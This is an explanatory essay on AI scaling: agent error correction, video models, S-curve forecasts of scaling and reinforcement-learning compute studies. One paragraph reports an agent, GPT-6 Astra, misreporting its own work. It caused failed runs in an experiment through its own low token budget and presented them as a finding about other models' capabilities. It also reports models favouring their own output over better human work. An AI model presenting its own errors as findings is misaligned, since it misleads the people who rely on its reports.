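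The calculation leaves out the ability that impressed Zhang most in o1, which is correcting mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent notices a failed step with probability $d$ and can try it once more. The chance of getting through the step becomes

$$q = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With $p$ at 95% and $d$ at 80%, $q$ is 98.8%, and ten steps succeed about 89% of the time. If the agent notices only 20% of its failures, that falls to about 66%. So an agent can gain almost as much from noticing its errors as from making far fewer of them. This assumes the agent can undo the mistake, which it can with a line of code but rarely with a sent email.

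Agents can now complete fairly long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If such a task took a hundred steps and a single error ruined it, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time to reach that score. The score doesn't show how much of the agent's success comes from making fewer errors and how much from correcting them.

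Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of single answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones, and ran each several times on 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants. But they solved every group when succeeding at least once in four tries was enough. They could do the tasks but didn't do them every time, and checking and retrying should help most in that situation.

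To benefit, though, an agent has to recognize that something has gone wrong. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Epoch's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. More reasoning will not help an agent that accepts a bad result, so the pessimism in the simple calculation is still partly justified for open-ended work.

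### Images and video

In 2024 OpenAI was also extending its models beyond text. In February it announced Sora, which generates video from written descriptions, and in May it released GPT-4o, a single model for text, sound and images. Zhang also wrote an illustrated reverse engineering of Sora, Sora关键技术逆向工程图解. *Unveiling Sora*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarizes what appears to be this essay.

OpenAI had disclosed the outline of Sora's design. Sora compresses a video and cuts it into patches, each covering a small area over a short time, which serve as tokens do in text. A Transformer starts from random noise in these patches and removes it step by step. The essay added a guess about the missing parts, which was that the compression stage resembled TECO, a design for keeping long videos consistent, more than MAGVIT-v2, a rival design from Google. The guess is hard to check because OpenAI's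 *Video generation models as world simulators* omits the details of the model and its implementation.

Whether such systems learn how the world works matters more for AGI than how they compress video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* called the original Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video" and said that simple behaviors such as object permanence (objects continuing to exist while out of sight) had emerged from scaling up pre-training. OpenAI has offered no Sora product since April 26, 2026, but that may have been a commercial decision and is weak evidence about whether training on video can teach a model physics.

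Reasoning has advanced much further. Kelly and colleagues mention progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and the formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean, both from 2026. In their test, however, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text and symbols. One task is to look at a picture of a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam. A model that misses a mug can still get the count wrong after reasoning for a long time.

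The 73% depends partly on how many of the prompts use images and on the choice of starting prompts, each of which at least one of five earlier models had failed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern when it sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures, inferring what an image implies for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so asking a second model to check the first would often repeat the error. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions designed to be easy for people.

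These results are evidence against the idea that better reasoning would make up for poor vision, but weaker evidence against the view that it was right to work on reasoning first, since the best models still answered almost all of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly on a single try.

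## His 2025 forecast that scaling comes in successive S-curves

Zhang wrote about scaling again in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. His essay S型智能增长曲线：从Deepseek R1看Scaling Law的未来 ("The S-Shaped Growth Curve of Intelligence: The Future of Scaling Laws as Seen from DeepSeek R1") argues that no single scaling law continues forever. Extra computing power brings small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again, so progress continues only if developers find something else to scale.

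Li Wei (立委, 2025), a friend of Zhang's, replied to the essay within weeks in *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, which names Zhang as the author and lists the main points. Architect published an unsigned English digest, *Can S‑Curve Theory Explain the Limits of Large‑Model Scaling Laws?*, which doesn't name Zhang but follows the same argument and gives formulas for it.

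### One curve for each stage

A developer can spend computing power on pre-training, on reinforcement learning or at test time. The digest gives each of these stages its own S-curve:

$$P(C)=\frac{P_{max}}{1+e^{-K(C-C_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $C$ is the compute used in that stage, and $P_{max}$ is the ceiling. $C_0$ is the midpoint, where performance is half the ceiling and rising fastest. $K$ sets the steepness. Performance rises from 10% to 90% of the ceiling over about $4.4/K$ units of compute.

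The digest contrasts this curve with the Chinchilla law, but gains are limited under that law too. The loss never falls below $E$, and each tenfold increase in model size reduces it by less than the one before. The S-curve adds a slow start. Many test scores do start slowly, but a score can stay near zero while the underlying skill improves steadily, as in the ten-step problems of the emergence debate.

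### Ability density

Within pre-training, the digest distinguishes three abilities: language, world knowledge and logical reasoning. Language improves fastest and reasoning slowest. The proposed cause is ability density, the share of the training data that carries signal for an ability $A$:

$$D_A=\frac{\text{tokens containing signals for } A}{\text{total training tokens}}$$

Almost any sentence is an example of grammar, while worked-out reasoning appears mostly in code, mathematics and scientific problems. A higher density is supposed to give a larger $K$. In Li Wei's list, the abilities grow in successive phases, with common-sense knowledge after language, and reasoning last.

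The digest doesn't derive the link between density and steepness, but a simple assumption produces it. Suppose a model learns an ability only from the tokens that contain signals for it. After $C$ units of training it has then had only $D_A C$ units of useful practice, and the exponent becomes

$$K(D_A C-C_0)=K D_A\left(C-\frac{C_0}{D_A}\right)$$

With a tenth of the density, the curve is a tenth as steep and reaches its midpoint at ten times the compute. The assumption is too strong, because a model also learns grammar from proofs, and training on code may improve its reasoning elsewhere. The definition also doesn't specify how to decide which tokens contain signals for reasoning.

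Two remedies follow from the hypothesis. One is to put more code, mathematics and scientific problems into the training data, which leaves less room for everything else. The other is to place much of this material near the end of pre-training, in the annealing stage, when developers gradually shrink the adjustments to the parameters. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, of which 500 billion involve reasoning. The density of reasoning data is 5% overall, but if all of it comes in the last trillion tokens, the density there is 50%. The total amount is the same, so any benefit must come from the order, perhaps because later training overwrites less of what the model learned last.

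Reinforcement learning takes the same idea further. According to Li Wei's list, looking for reasoning in natural text by brute force is inefficient, and reinforcement learning with synthetic data is more rational. R1-Zero's results fit this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that its reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. This training greatly improved its performance in competition mathematics. But the result would look the same if the base model could already solve the problems and needed only a little training to do so reliably.

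### What a plateau can and can't prove

According to the digest, the sum of several S-curves is itself an S-curve, only taller. This is true if the curves rise at about the same time, but not in general. For example, if two curves each have a ceiling of 1 and a $K$ of 4, with midpoints at 2 and 8, their sum is 0.5 at $C=2$, stays within 0.003 of 1 from $C=3.5$ to $C=6.5$, and then climbs to almost 2 by $C=10$. The sum of two curves with the same ceiling and $K$ has a single period of fast growth only if their midpoints are within about $2.63/K$ of each other, which is 0.66 here.

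A laboratory at $C=5$ would see no improvement from extra compute and might conclude that it had reached the ceiling, even though half the growth was still to come. The error in the digest weakens the case for successive curves, because they can produce exactly this pattern of a flat stretch followed by new growth.

Measurements from the early part of a curve are no better guide to its height. Far below the midpoint, growth is almost exponential:

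$$P(C)\approx P_{max}\,e^{K(C-C_0)}$$

A higher ceiling with a later midpoint therefore gives nearly the same early values. Suppose $K=1$, and one curve has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint of 10, while a second has a ceiling of 10 and a midpoint of about 12.3. They differ by less than 1% at $C=5$, but by $C=15$ the first has reached 0.99 and the second 9.4.

So even someone who is sure that AI progress follows an S-curve may not know when it will slow down. For processes that forecasters don't understand, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends defaulting to Lindy's Law, under which a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. In February 2025, this rule would have given scaling another four and a half years if counted from GPT-3, but only five months if counted from o1. The rule doesn't settle whether o1 began a new process or continued the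 old one, and Zhang's forecast depends on that distinction.

After his three curves flatten, according to the digest, a new architecture or algorithm may start another, and a chain of such curves would look like continued exponential growth. The digest compares this to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It doesn't date the plateaus or AGI, or identify the next innovation. Almost any outcome would fit the forecast, since a slowdown could be the end of one curve and a speed-up the start of the next, so testing it requires measuring the curve for a particular stage.

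### Measured curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters, trained it on mathematics problems, and tracked the share of its attempts that were right on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the results with

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

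where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. This is the digest's S-curve with the logarithm of compute in place of compute itself, and the difference matters a good deal. Getting from 10% to 90% of the gain now takes a multiple of the earlier compute rather than a fixed extra amount. The multiple is 81 if $B$ is 1 and 9 if $B$ is 2.

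The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This supports Zhang's expectation that reinforcement learning has its own S-curve, at least when the method is stable and the model and set of problems are fixed.

Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better than others in short runs had lower ceilings. A pass rate also can't go above 100%, so a curve that flattens near that level may only mean that the test has no hard problems left.

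Other researchers have fitted different curves to similar training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds a power law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give theoretical grounds for both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. A straight line has no ceiling, but the two are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run. When $B$ is 1, moving from 25% to 75% of the total gain takes nine times the compute, and over that range a straight line through the midpoint is off by at most about 2.5% of the total gain.

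Cheng and colleagues also examined whether pre-training might set a ceiling, as it would if reinforcement learning only made a model use abilities it already had. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both before and after training it on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy found in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question, though a larger sample might have included it.

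The effect on what the model could solve also varied. In most cases, especially in mathematics, the trained model was right more often on one try but solved fewer problems than the original model when each had 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely managed, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Reinforcement learning can therefore make rare solutions practical to find. Cheng and colleagues prove that this can happen without the model learning any new strategies, so the BoxNet result doesn't rule out a limit set by pre-training.

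### Grok 3 and larger base models

Pre-training is also central to an unsigned commentary on Grok 3, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. NewBeeNLP's *Do Scaling Laws Still Hold?* and Architect's *Does Scaling Law Still Hold for Grok 3?* appear to summarize the same text. The commentary uses the three stages of Zhang's essay, but neither summary names him, so the views may not be his.

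The commentary ranks the stages by the improvement they give for the same compute, with test time first, reinforcement learning second and pre-training last. It attributes the slowdown in pre-training to a shortage of new data. In the Chinchilla equation, if $D$ can't grow, a developer can still shrink the term $A/N^\alpha$ by enlarging the model. DeepMind estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34, so a model ten times larger cuts that term by a little over half. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by the same proportion, but takes ten times as much compute.

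Grok 3 reportedly used ten times the compute of Grok 2. A balanced use of that compute would make both the model and the data about three times larger, but if xAI could only double its data, the model had to grow about fivefold. The commentary's guess for either case was 200 to 500 billion parameters. It suggested that xAI might accept such an inefficient method because reinforcement learning gains more from a larger base model. When reinforcement learning and test-time compute reach their ceilings, a developer could enlarge the base model again to raise both ceilings. NewBeeNLP's version describes this cycle as a possible path toward AGI. This path needs no new kind of scaling, unlike the outlook in the S-curve essay.

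The hypothesis has some support. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a much larger sparse model had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these results, reports that the larger model overtook the smaller with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two also differed in design and pre-training, so size may not explain the whole gap. The power-law study also found that the gain in learning efficiency levels off as models grow, which would make each round of the cycle less useful.

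Chinese researchers were divided over how much compute still mattered. In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, Li Guojie (李国杰, 2025) wrote that DeepSeek had disproved the belief that progress required massive computing power. He expected a period led by better algorithms and architectures, with more attention to data and more measured growth in compute. Pre-training was still improving, however. According to Tunguz's *gemini 3 proves pretraining scaling laws intact*, when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pre-training and post-training and saw "no walls in sight". Vinyals was describing his own company's product. His remark is also compatible with Li's view, because "better" may refer to methods as much as to scale.

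### Whether test time has its own curve

Li Wei accepted the idea of S-curves but thought there were two, one for pre-training and one shared by reinforcement learning and test time. R1 users could switch its long reasoning on or off, but they couldn't deepen that reasoning by giving it more time. Training had fixed how it reasoned, and it still produced one token after another, without exploring alternatives the way a game-playing program does. He argued that there is no meaningful test-time scaling law if nobody can vary test-time compute.

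That was true of R1's chat interface but not of reasoning models generally. OpenAI's o3-mini, released two weeks before his reply, let developers choose between three levels of reasoning effort. Anyone could also use more compute through self-consistency by adding attempts.

Benchmark results collected by Epoch AI can be used to roughly separate the two effects in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the company built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored about 6 percentage points higher at the same answer length, and letting it reason up to 30 times longer added another 28 points. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 on a mock version of the AIME. More test-time compute had a large effect of its own, but Li Wei was right that the two curves aren't independent,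 because the model had to learn how to use the extra length through reinforcement learning.

His other objection was that longer reasoning delays every reply, whereas pre-training can take months without making users wait any longer for an answer. He expected users to lose patience soon. Supporters might answer that a week of computing would be worthwhile for something like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Li Wei replied that it was far from clear whether LLMs could do such a thing, and that extreme cases couldn't establish a general scaling law anyway.

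Within three weeks Li Wei was more hopeful. In *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (Li Wei, 2025), he calls Zhang one of the earliest advocates of the three curves in China. He had put his objection to Zhang, who agreed that for the time being nobody could control a model's test-time compute. But Li Wei had since tried OpenAI's "deep research" feature, which breaks a question into parts, searches for sources and writes a report. It reasoned for up to ten minutes instead of the usual one or two, and gave different results. He took this as an early sign of test-time scaling and imagined models working for hours or days on projects that would take people months.

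In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. This largely answers Li Wei's doubt about feasibility, though one proof can't show how results vary with thinking time. His worry about waiting is also less pressing now, because people can hand a task to an agent and do something else while it works.

### Progress since the essay

AI capabilities showed no sign of an overall plateau by late 2026. In a September 2026 analysis of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month o1 appeared. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above the earlier trend.

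An index plotted against time can't show how much compute each point required. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Increases this large are practical only while the reinforcement learning stage is small. A run like R1-Zero's could grow tenfold and still use less than 40% as much compute as pre-training, but after another tenfold increase it would use almost four times as much as pre-training.
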